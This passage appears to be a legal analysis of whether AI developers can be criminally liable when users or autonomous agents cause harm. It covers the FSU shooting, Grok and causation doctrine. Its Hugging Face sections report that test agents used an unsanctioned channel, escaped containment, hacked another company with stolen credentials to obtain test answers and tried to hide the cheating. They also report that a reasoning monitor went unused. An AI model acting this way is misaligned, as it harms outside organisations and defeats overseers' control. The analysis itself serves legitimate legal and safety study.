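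The case against Backpage, a classified advertising website, is a better example of evidence of a company's purpose. Federal prosecutors charged its managers in 2018 with promoting prostitution. According to Just Security, Backpage's staff edited adverts to hide what was being sold, coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators and capped the number of reports the site made about exploited children. Two executives pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a jury convicted three others, one of them only of money laundering.

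Just Security compares Backpage with the courier FedEx and identifies three differences that seem to have mattered: how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. OpenAI is vulnerable on the first, because ChatGPT's answers concerned a particular campus and particular guns. But hundreds of millions of people use the same service lawfully, and OpenAI did not design it for killers. A developer that sold a model trained to plan robberies would have a much weaker defence.

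Describing what he is looking for, Uthmeier told reporters that people should be held accountable if they knew such tragedies might happen and carried on for profit. That sounds like recklessness, which could support a manslaughter charge, rather than complicity. Florida prosecutors tried something similar in 1999, when they charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with manslaughter and a form of murder that does not require an intent to kill, over a crash that killed 110 people. They dropped those charges in 2001, when the company pleaded no contest to mishandling hazardous waste.

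### What the developer knew

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot run by a developer called Marlow AI when a shopping centre is busiest and how to clear a jammed rifle. He then kills three people at the shopping centre.

If nobody at Marlow had read his messages, and the company had tested its safeguards as carefully as its competitors do, Marlow would almost certainly not be guilty of any crime. The collective knowledge doctrine would not help prosecutors, because no employee knew any of the relevant facts. Marlow would be at greater legal risk if it had switched off its monitoring to avoid finding out about users like him. But wilful blindness normally requires someone to suspect a particular fact, so a general belief that some customers are dangerous might not be enough.

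Now suppose Marlow's software flags the account and an employee reads it. She tells her manager that the man is going to shoot people at the shopping centre. The manager, afraid of bad publicity, neither closes the account nor calls the police. A week later the chatbot explains how to clear the rifle, and the man attacks the next day.

In this case, Marlow's manager knew what the person Marlow helped was planning, but did not want anyone to die. Under American complicity law, that lack of intent would probably protect both Marlow and the manager from a murder conviction. FedEx allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after warnings from two federal agencies and Congress, but the judge in its criminal case reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove it intended the drugs to be distributed illegally.

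Manslaughter would be a realistic charge. Unlike the parents of the Michigan school shooter, Marlow had no legal duty to control the killer. But prosecutors could argue that they would not need to prove such a duty, because the chatbot's advice about the rifle was Marlow's own act rather than a failure to act.

Some places also directly punish people who knowingly help with a crime. New York's offence of criminal facilitation covers people who believe they are probably helping someone commit a serious crime, if their conduct does help. In England, it is an offence to do something that could help a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help it, unless it was reasonable to act that way. The manager could be guilty in either place without wanting the attack, if a court accepted that keeping the account open was an act.

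Finally, suppose nobody at Marlow knew about this man, but the company had found in tests that the chatbot helped plan attacks in a third of long conversations. The head of safety asked for six weeks to fix the problem. The chief executive refused because a rival was about to launch a model.

Marlow is not an accomplice, because the chief executive knew of no particular crime. A jury would have to decide whether releasing the chatbot was reckless or culpably negligent. The prosecution would say that the company understood the danger and could have reduced it with a short delay. Marlow would answer that its chatbot helps millions of people, that the killer could have looked up the same information, and that no law sets how often a safeguard may fail. The prosecution would also have to prove that the chatbot's answers caused the deaths.

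According to Just Security, a developer might be liable if it ignored repeated, credible warnings that its model was facilitating specific, imminent and serious harm, and refused to adopt feasible safeguards. Marlow's test results might not count as such warnings, since they indicated only that some users would get dangerous help. Reports of two earlier attacks planned with the chatbot would make the case against Marlow much stronger. If Marlow had also told customers that the model passed its tests, prosecutors might prefer to charge it with fraud.

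Florida's civil complaint, for example, alleges that Altman pushed out GPT-4o, a model available during most of Ikner's conversations, without enough safety review and despite warnings from OpenAI's own scientists. The state has not proved this. If its criminal investigators found documents that proved it, they would have a stronger case for manslaughter than for murder.

### Must a developer warn the police?

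The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raises a different problem from the FSU shooting because OpenAI's staff had seen some of the attacker's messages. In February 2026 the attacker killed eight people and injured dozens more. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but the attacker opened another. Michigan Public, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that alarmed staff considered telling the police but the company decided against it. OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

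The evidence of knowledge is stronger here than in the FSU case, but the evidence of help is weaker. OpenAI closed the account its staff had reviewed, so the main complaint is that it failed to warn anyone. Neither American nor Canadian law generally requires people to report a crime they think someone is planning, but there are exceptions for particular relationships. For example, California's highest court ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, though a therapist who fails to do this faces a lawsuit rather than a prosecution.

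US federal law allows communications services to give users' messages to the police in an emergency, but does not require them to. They must, however, report child sexual abuse images they find. In a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

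OpenAI sometimes reports users to law enforcement. Gestión's *Condenan en Florida a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026) describes the conviction of Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst who admitted using ChatGPT to plan the murder of his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI had told the FBI about his repeated threats and the plan he described. The case shows that a developer can recognise some plots in time, but it doesn't show how many plots developers miss or how many harmless users they would report to the police under a stricter rule.

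On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking them to adopt five safeguards. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that these include human review of high-risk conversations about firearms and referral of serious threats to the police or mental health teams. The prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police to users who say they plan to hurt others. Their letters do not create a legal duty, but they could become evidence in a later case, as the Food and Drug Administration's letter about rats did against John Park. A company that has received such a warning will find it harder to claim it never considered the risk.

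### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the publication of facts, including many that criminals find useful. A state can punish incitement only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. But speech that is part of a crime has no protection, so someone who tells a burglar an alarm code cannot use free speech as a defense.

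A federal appeals court considered where to draw this line in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A murderer had followed a published manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued the publisher. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it had intended to help criminals. The court let the case go ahead, but stressed how much its decision depended on that intent.

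The free speech defence adds little in a murder case against a developer, because a prosecutor already has to prove that someone meant to help. It matters more in a manslaughter case, because if a company could be guilty for carelessly supplying true information, the publishers of chemistry textbooks and gun manuals might be guilty too. A prosecutor could reply that an AI system, unlike a textbook, answers a user's questions while he describes what he wants to do.

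Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The most relevant ruling came in a Florida lawsuit against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, and she let the mother argue that the app was a defective product. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. OpenAI has asked another Florida court to dismiss three lawsuits over the FSU shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

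Other courts have treated operators as potentially responsible for their chatbots' answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. In 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed a defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because the plaintiff had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Both were civil cases about false statements, so they offer little guidance on true statements that help a murderer.

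A developer might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. It protects a social network from most claims over its users' posts. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer looks more like an author than a host. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated content. Developers can reply that a model's answers derive from text that other people wrote, but the law does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content.

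Section 230's immunity would matter more in a Florida prosecution than in a federal one, because the law overrides conflicting state laws but does not limit federal criminal law. For example, a California judge threw out state pimping charges against Backpage's managers because of Section 230, before federal prosecutors brought their own case.

The two defences also conflict, because the more OpenAI presents ChatGPT's answers as its own protected speech, the harder it is to argue that somebody else provided them.

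### The French investigation of Grok

French prosecutors are trying a more direct approach by investigating X for suspected offences that include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images. They began the investigation in January 2025 over X's algorithms. They later extended it to X's chatbot, Grok, after Grok posted claims in French that denied the purpose of the gas chambers at Auschwitz and after users had it produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. X denies wrongdoing and calls the investigation political.

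Holocaust denial is a crime in France, so prosecutors do not have to connect Grok's posts to a later crime by a user. When a user asks for an illegal image and Grok makes it, the company's own system performs the central part of the forbidden act. ChatGPT's answers about the student union and the shotgun, by contrast, would have been lawful in almost any other conversation.

French law is also less demanding about an accomplice's state of mind. An accomplice must knowingly help with the crime but need not want it to succeed. However, a French company is generally guilty only through the acts of its governing bodies or representatives, so prosecutors would still need to connect the offence to someone with authority to act for the company. What senior people knew when the complaints arrived, and how quickly they responded, would probably be central to any trial.

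### The civil suits against OpenAI

Most of the legal pressure on OpenAI remains civil. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued it in their own courts. The states coordinated their complaints, which share large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent.

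None of the eight states needs to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a user to hurt somebody. The complaints also cover AI agents that acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa has brought a separate count over how OpenAI tested those agents.

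## Who is guilty when an AI agent breaks the law on its own?

In the Florida State University case, prosecutors have a human suspect and are asking whether OpenAI helped him. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without any human telling them to. A person who did the same could expect charges under the main American hacking law. That law is hard to use against OpenAI because it requires someone to have intended the break-in.

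### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test in which a model must turn each of 898 real software flaws into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that normally stop them from doing such work. The agents ran in a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

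OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, according to Senate testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a channel OpenAI had not meant them to have, and about 700 took part in the attack, looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions they took between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's systems, according to *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026). The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests.

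Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and called the incident "unprecedented".

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a fuller account. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message channel and saw agents reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these observations were, and the hacking tests resumed within days. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff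 more than a day before the break-in.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review the records of its own hacking tests. It found that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake. It had told the models they had no internet access, but some test environments were connected.

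### Access, authorisation and intent

The hacking offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 closest to these facts is section 1030(a)(2). It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it.

The agents' access is easy to prove, because they copied data from Hugging Face's servers and the Act covers practically any computer connected to the internet. It is harder to prove that OpenAI accessed the servers. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, but someone whose hijacked laptop attacks a bank has not committed a crime against the bank. Federal law treats a person who "willfully" causes someone else to do a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. A court might extend that rule to a company that acts through an AI agent, but because the rule requires willfulness, the company's guilt would still depend on what somebody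 there meant to happen.

Lack of authorisation is the simplest element here. Hugging Face had not given permission, and the agents used stolen credentials. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "arguably unauthorized".

Authorisation is less clear when an agent works for a customer. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because its browsing agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The account holders had consented. A judge thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and issued an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, finds it significant that the court applied existing law to an agent without looking for a human behind each visit. But Perplexity had built its agent to visit Amazon, so the access was not accidental.

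Intent is the main obstacle to prosecution in the Hugging Face case. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee said it wanted prosecutors to focus on people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files without permission. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the crime requires someone to "knowingly hack a website".

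The agents' behaviour looked purposeful. They searched for the answers, chose a target and, according to the Senate testimony, spent days trying to hide that they had cheated. Prosecutors would treat similar conduct by a person as strong evidence of guilt. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* cites the scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions, not by whether it has a mind.

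Even if a court accepted that argument, it would have found intent in the agents, which are neither legal persons nor employees whose crimes count as the company's. The Australian idea that a court can infer a company's intentions from its systems would not obviously help either, since OpenAI had designed its test environment to contain the agents.

Judging intent by function could also produce odd results. Anthropic had told its models that they were offline, so the models may have treated real companies' computers as part of the exercise. A court might then find intent in OpenAI's agents but not in Anthropic's, even though neither company wanted a break-in.

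### The Morris worm

The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Act. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) compares the incident with the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in the code made the program spread much faster than he expected, and it overwhelmed many of the machines it reached. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) puts the total at about 6,000, or roughly a tenth of the internet. A Cornell inquiry concluded that Morris probably had not intended the chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences.

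A jury convicted Morris under the 1986 Act, and a judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended to cause damage. The appeal court disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage. Congress later rewrote this part of the Act, but under two of its current damage offences, a person who intentionally breaks into a computer can still be guilty of causing damage they did not intend.

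The comparison fails because Morris's conviction depended on his intent to access computers without permission, whereas OpenAI did not expect its agents' access. Morris wrote his program to enter such computers, and only the damage surprised him. OpenAI's position would be similar if it had told the agents to take the answers from Hugging Face and they had accidentally crashed the website.

Cohen and colleagues also rely on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 civil case in which a court allowed a claim that a remote software update had unintentionally damaged a customer's car. But Porsche had chosen to send the update to customers' cars, so the case, like *Morris*, supports liability for unintended damage when the access itself was intended.

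### Could a developer be guilty anyway?

A company that uses an agent as a tool to commit a crime is guilty, just as a burglar who uses a crowbar is. Suppose an employee acting for Marlow AI, the invented developer, tells an agent to break into a rival's server and copy next year's price list. The employee intended the access and would be guilty, and so would Marlow under vicarious corporate liability, even though the agent worked out for itself how to get in.

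A vaguer instruction makes the case harder. If Marlow asks the agent to "find out what our rival will charge next year", it may expect the agent to read trade magazines. Alston & Bird suggest that courts might then ask whether a break-in was a foreseeable result of the instruction. But foreseeability is normally a test for negligence, and the Act requires intent. The evidence against Marlow would be much stronger if its agents had broken into rivals' servers the last five times it gave this instruction, and it gave it again. A jury could then reasonably infer that Marlow wanted a break-in, because it knew one would almost certainly happen.

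OpenAI's instructions fall somewhere between these examples, because it asked the agents to attack software, but only the targets in the test. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes the social scientist Hannes Cools, who objects to describing the agents as acting on their own because "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". He is right that people made that decision, but it is better evidence of recklessness than of intent, since choosing to test agents without safeguards is not the same as choosing to enter Hugging Face.

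Section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could plausibly use it against a company that disables safeguards while its test environment still has some connection to the outside world. Their argument addresses recklessness about the damage, but the section also requires intentional access, so running a test recklessly is not enough.

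This obstacle is specific to hacking offences. If the agents had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, prosecutors could consider manslaughter, which does not require intent to enter the hospital's systems.

Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI ran its test recklessly because it knew the models were skilled hackers, gave them 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and did not use monitoring software it already had. OpenAI could respond that measuring a model's full hacking ability requires removing the safeguards, that it had tested the closed environment, and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Above the Law compares the exercise to a crash test and finds no sign of criminal recklessness. That seems right on the evidence made public so far, which suggests that several people each missed part of the danger. Internal documents could still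 show that someone understood it.

Wilful blindness could help to prove what a company knew. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. If a Marlow engineer warned that agents were probably getting onto the internet and a manager responded by switching off the activity logs, both requirements would be met. OpenAI's failure to monitor its hacking tests would count as wilful blindness only if someone had left the monitoring off to avoid finding out. The company was already monitoring many of its other training runs, which suggests the failure was more likely an oversight than deliberate.

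Prosecutors might use the collective knowledge doctrine to combine what different employees knew. The team that saw the unauthorised internet access in May and the people who restarted the hacking tests in July each knew some of the relevant facts. But the doctrine is controversial even for proving knowledge, and combining what several people knew would not show that any of them wanted the agents to enter another company's computers.

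The legal position would be different if staff watched an intrusion and let it continue. Suppose Marlow's engineers see their agents inside a bank's computers at noon and leave them running until evening because the results are interesting. The first entry was an accident, but a prosecutor could argue that Marlow intended the access from noon onwards. OpenAI says it discovered its agents' activity on 19 July, several days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended.

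### Could OpenAI claim to be surprised?

AI developers had reported milder versions of this behaviour for years. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model described a hacking exercise with a broken target, in which the model exploited a mistake in the test setup to get the answer. OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face incident links to a decade-old example of an AI system exploiting flaws in its task. There were also the company's internal warnings in May and the trouble in early July.

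California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to YAC News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly reported only 27. The larger figure does not show how many of these incidents came before July or how serious they were. The two figures may reflect different definitions of losing control, but if OpenAI deliberately understated the public number, prosecutors might find deception easier to prove than hacking, as they did with Boeing and Cruise.

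Published warnings are most useful for proving negligence, because they show what a careful developer would have expected. They help prove recklessness only if the people who approved the test knew about the warnings and understood that they applied to that test. They do little to prove intent unless escapes had become so frequent that another escape was almost certain.

The Hugging Face intrusion was a very public warning to every developer. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the British law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in this position to find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen the consequences. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved each decision to reduce safeguards. Such a record could show that a company took care, but it could also prove that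 a named manager understood the danger. It therefore protects the company only if the precautions were reasonable.

### A gap in British law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates a similar problem. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that the offence covers OpenAI's conduct and says the law may not cover companies that negligently or recklessly release a system capable of hacking.

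Section 3 of the Act does not fill the gap, because it covers people who are reckless about whether they will impair a computer only if they know that what they are doing to that computer is unauthorised. As in the American Act, recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the intrusion. Britain's new senior manager rule would not fill the gap either, because a manager would first have to commit the whole offence.

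Parliament could create an offence of recklessly allowing an AI system to break into computers. It would have to decide whether the offence should cover a well-run test that goes wrong. That decision might affect how willing developers are to disclose such accidents.

### Would civil law work better?

Many lawyers think negligence and product liability suit these incidents better than hacking law, because neither requires proof that anyone intended a break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent can limit statutes written for human hackers. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm praised the courts' ability to adapt old principles of liability to new situations.

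Negligence fits the Hugging Face incident fairly well. A court could ask whether a careful developer would have run the monitoring software or followed up the warnings from May, without having to find a guilty mind. Product liability fits less well, since the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never sold. Product liability would be more useful if a customer bought an agent to book flights and the agent broke into an airline's computer systems.

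Victims can also sue for their losses under the hacking law, but they must show a violation, so they face the same difficulty over intent. Congress also expressly ruled out lawsuits under this law for negligent software design.

A civil claim for compensation also needs a victim who wants to bring one. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its help. A business may have good reasons not to sue a powerful partner, but a prosecutor can act without the victim's support.

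The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would put less weight on blame. It regards such incidents as "normal accidents" of complex technology and points out that the Morris worm led to the first national team for responding to computer emergencies. It fears that banning whole categories of experiment would slow progress without making anyone safer. But a government can assign blame and also prepare for future incidents, as the United States did when it prosecuted Morris and set up the response team.

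### The lawsuits, the Senate hearing and federal prosecutors

On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking statute, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to do so. The statute is part of the state's criminal code, but LASST is using it in a civil case through a law against unfair business practices. LASST wants an injunction and no damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

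LASST relies partly on a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents AI developers and users from arguing in their defence in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law rules out OpenAI's most obvious defence but does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, so LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. If the case proceeds, it could produce one of the first rulings on what a developer must know before its agents' intrusion counts as its own. OpenAI could also defeat the case on a narrower point by showing that LASST has no right to sue over an attack on another organisation, although LASST says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident.

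The state's lawsuit in November avoids much of this difficulty. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and seeks an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Other states are still gathering evidence. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*), and Delaware has since served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

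The day after LASST sued, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, who was preparing a bill on the subject, said that people who make a product recklessly should be responsible for the damage it does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule probably would not have covered the intrusion into Hugging Face. Several of Hawley's fellow Republicans were more worried that new restrictions would help China overtake the United States.

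Federal prosecutors do not appear to have announced by early December 2026 whether they would bring charges over the incident. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. In June, President Trump had signed an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases involving AI, including the use of agents to obtain data unlawfully. But the order cannot change the elements of the offence, so prosecutors would still have to prove that someone intended the access.

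## Can anyone prove that the product caused the harm?

Proving intent is the main obstacle to a hacking charge against OpenAI, but manslaughter does not require intent. To convict an AI developer of manslaughter, a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer caused a death. Other companies, a model whose answers nobody can fully predict, and a user who chose to kill may come between the developer's decisions and the death.

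Suppose Marlow AI, the fictional developer, licenses its model to a company that sells a hunting app. The app company writes its own instructions for the model and connects it to a search tool. A customer who has fallen out with his brother asks the app how to approach a cabin without being heard, and a week later he shoots his brother dead there. The prosecution would have to show that the weakness was in Marlow's model and not in the app company's changes, that better safeguards would have stopped this particular answer, and that the brother would have lived if the customer hadn't received it. If the jurors were 90% sure of each point, and the points were independent, they would be only about 73% sure of all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). They would also have to decide whether Marlow should be held responsible for a shooting that the customer chose to carry out.

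### Would the death have happened anyway?

In April 2010 Joshua Banka, a long-term drug user, died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years for selling heroin if death "results from" its use. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. One said only that his death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and it convicted Burrage.

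In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court reversed that conviction because the prosecution had not proved that the heroin was a but-for cause. Justice Scalia used a baseball example: if a team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, the victory results from that home run, but nobody would say so if the team won 5–2. Even a small contribution can be a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it, as when poison kills a man weakened by several diseases who would otherwise have survived.

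Under this test, a chatbot's answer caused an attack if it supplied the last thing the attacker needed, even if the attack had many other causes. The test excludes answers that made no difference. In the Florida case, for example, advice about a shotgun's safety catch is hard to treat as a but-for cause of the deaths, because the state says the victims were killed with a Glock.

The court did not decide what should happen when either of two causes would have been enough alone. If an attacker asked two chatbots and each gave him all the information he needed, neither answer would be a but-for cause, and both developers could escape liability unless the court made an exception.

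*Burrage* interprets one federal statute, so it does not bind the state courts that hear most homicide cases. Some of those courts accept a "substantial factor" as a cause, and five states had their own statutes on concurrent causes by 2014. Scalia thought such tests too vague for criminal law because they don't specify whether a drug must make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%.

### When someone else chooses to act

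A but-for cause may still not be a legal cause if another person's free decision, which lawyers call an intervening act, comes between it and the harm. The strictest version of this rule comes from *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), whose main passages appear in *Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary published on a New Zealand criminal law blog. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died.

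The House of Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death. The judges ruled that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely injects the drug. They quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging people to do something does not cause them to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil.

Small differences in the facts can decide whether the rule applies. The judges in *Kennedy* disapproved of an earlier manslaughter conviction of a man who had held a belt around a user's arm while the user injected himself. But in *R v Burgess* (2008), the Court of Appeal thought a jury could have convicted Jeffrey Byram, who had held the needle against his friend's vein while the friend pressed the plunger, because the two men might have given the injection together.

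English judges have since disagreed about how much the user must know. Benjamin Field pretended to love 69-year-old Peter Farquhar and stood to gain from his will. Farquhar died in 2015 after taking whisky and a sedative, and a jury convicted Field of murder. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, reasoning that Farquhar did not make an informed choice to drink because he did not know his companion wanted him dead. A different panel of the court rejected that reasoning in *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and so the decision to drink was his own. If the jury had found that Field secretly gave him the sedative, the case would have been straightforward murder, but the trial judge never asked the jury to decide that. The court said it would quash the conviction and certify a point of law so that prosecutors could take the issue to the Supreme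 Court.

If a secret wish to kill does not make the supplier of the whisky a cause of death, it is hard to see how a careless developer could be the cause of what a competent adult does with accurate information. A developer would be more exposed when the user is not competent or not informed, because *Kennedy* makes exceptions for children, vulnerable people, deception and mistake. A chatbot that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat therefore creates a clearer case on causation than one that correctly explains how a rifle works, because the person who eats the mushroom has not chosen to be poisoned.

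American courts more often ask whether the later act was foreseeable. A Michigan appeals court let the Crumbleys' case go to trial because a jury could find that they should have foreseen their son's shooting. This test protects developers less than the English rule does, although developers, like gun makers, rarely have a warning about a particular person.

### Can words cause a suicide?

Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself in Massachusetts in July 2014. She had spent nearly two weeks pressing him by text message to go through with it. During the attempt he became frightened and got out of the truck, and she told him by phone to get back in. She then listened and did not call for help.

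The trial judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter for ordering Roy back into the truck. He found her text messages reckless but held that they did not cause the death, because until that evening Roy was acting on his own plans. Roy then interrupted those plans himself by leaving the truck. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the conviction, treating the order to return as coercion that overpowered the will of a vulnerable 18-year-old.

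*Carter* shows that a developer cannot defeat every charge by arguing that its chatbot only produced words. But it is a demanding precedent for prosecutors, because Carter was Roy's closest confidante, knew his history, and gave him a direct instruction when he was trying to save himself. Her repeated urging before that was not enough to prove causation. A chatbot might have similar influence over a lonely teenager who had talked to it every day for months, but it would not have that influence over an adult whose factual questions it answered.

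### Seventeen years of argument over flight 447

The French trials over Air France flight 447 show how far judges can disagree about causation even when they largely agree that a company was at fault. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured its speed. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft stalled. The crew failed to correct the stall, and all 228 people on board died, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

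Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but an appeal court revived it in 2021. Even the trial prosecutors concluded that there was not enough evidence to establish blame. In April 2023 the trial court found Airbus negligent in four ways, including failing to replace a type of probe that had already caused problems. It also found Air France negligent, but acquitted both companies of manslaughter. The presiding judge said "a probable causal link isn't sufficient", according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). Both companies remained liable under civil law.

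Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both Airbus and Air France and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court's summary of its findings, lists four faults by Airbus. The cockpit display did not show the source of the failure. Airbus had not introduced a new procedure for recovering from a stall, although experts said the aircraft could still have been saved at 35,000 feet. Airbus rated the probe failures as "major" when a rating of "dangerous" would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft, and it was slow to warn airlines. Air France had trained its pilots poorly for this failure and had not learned enough from similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

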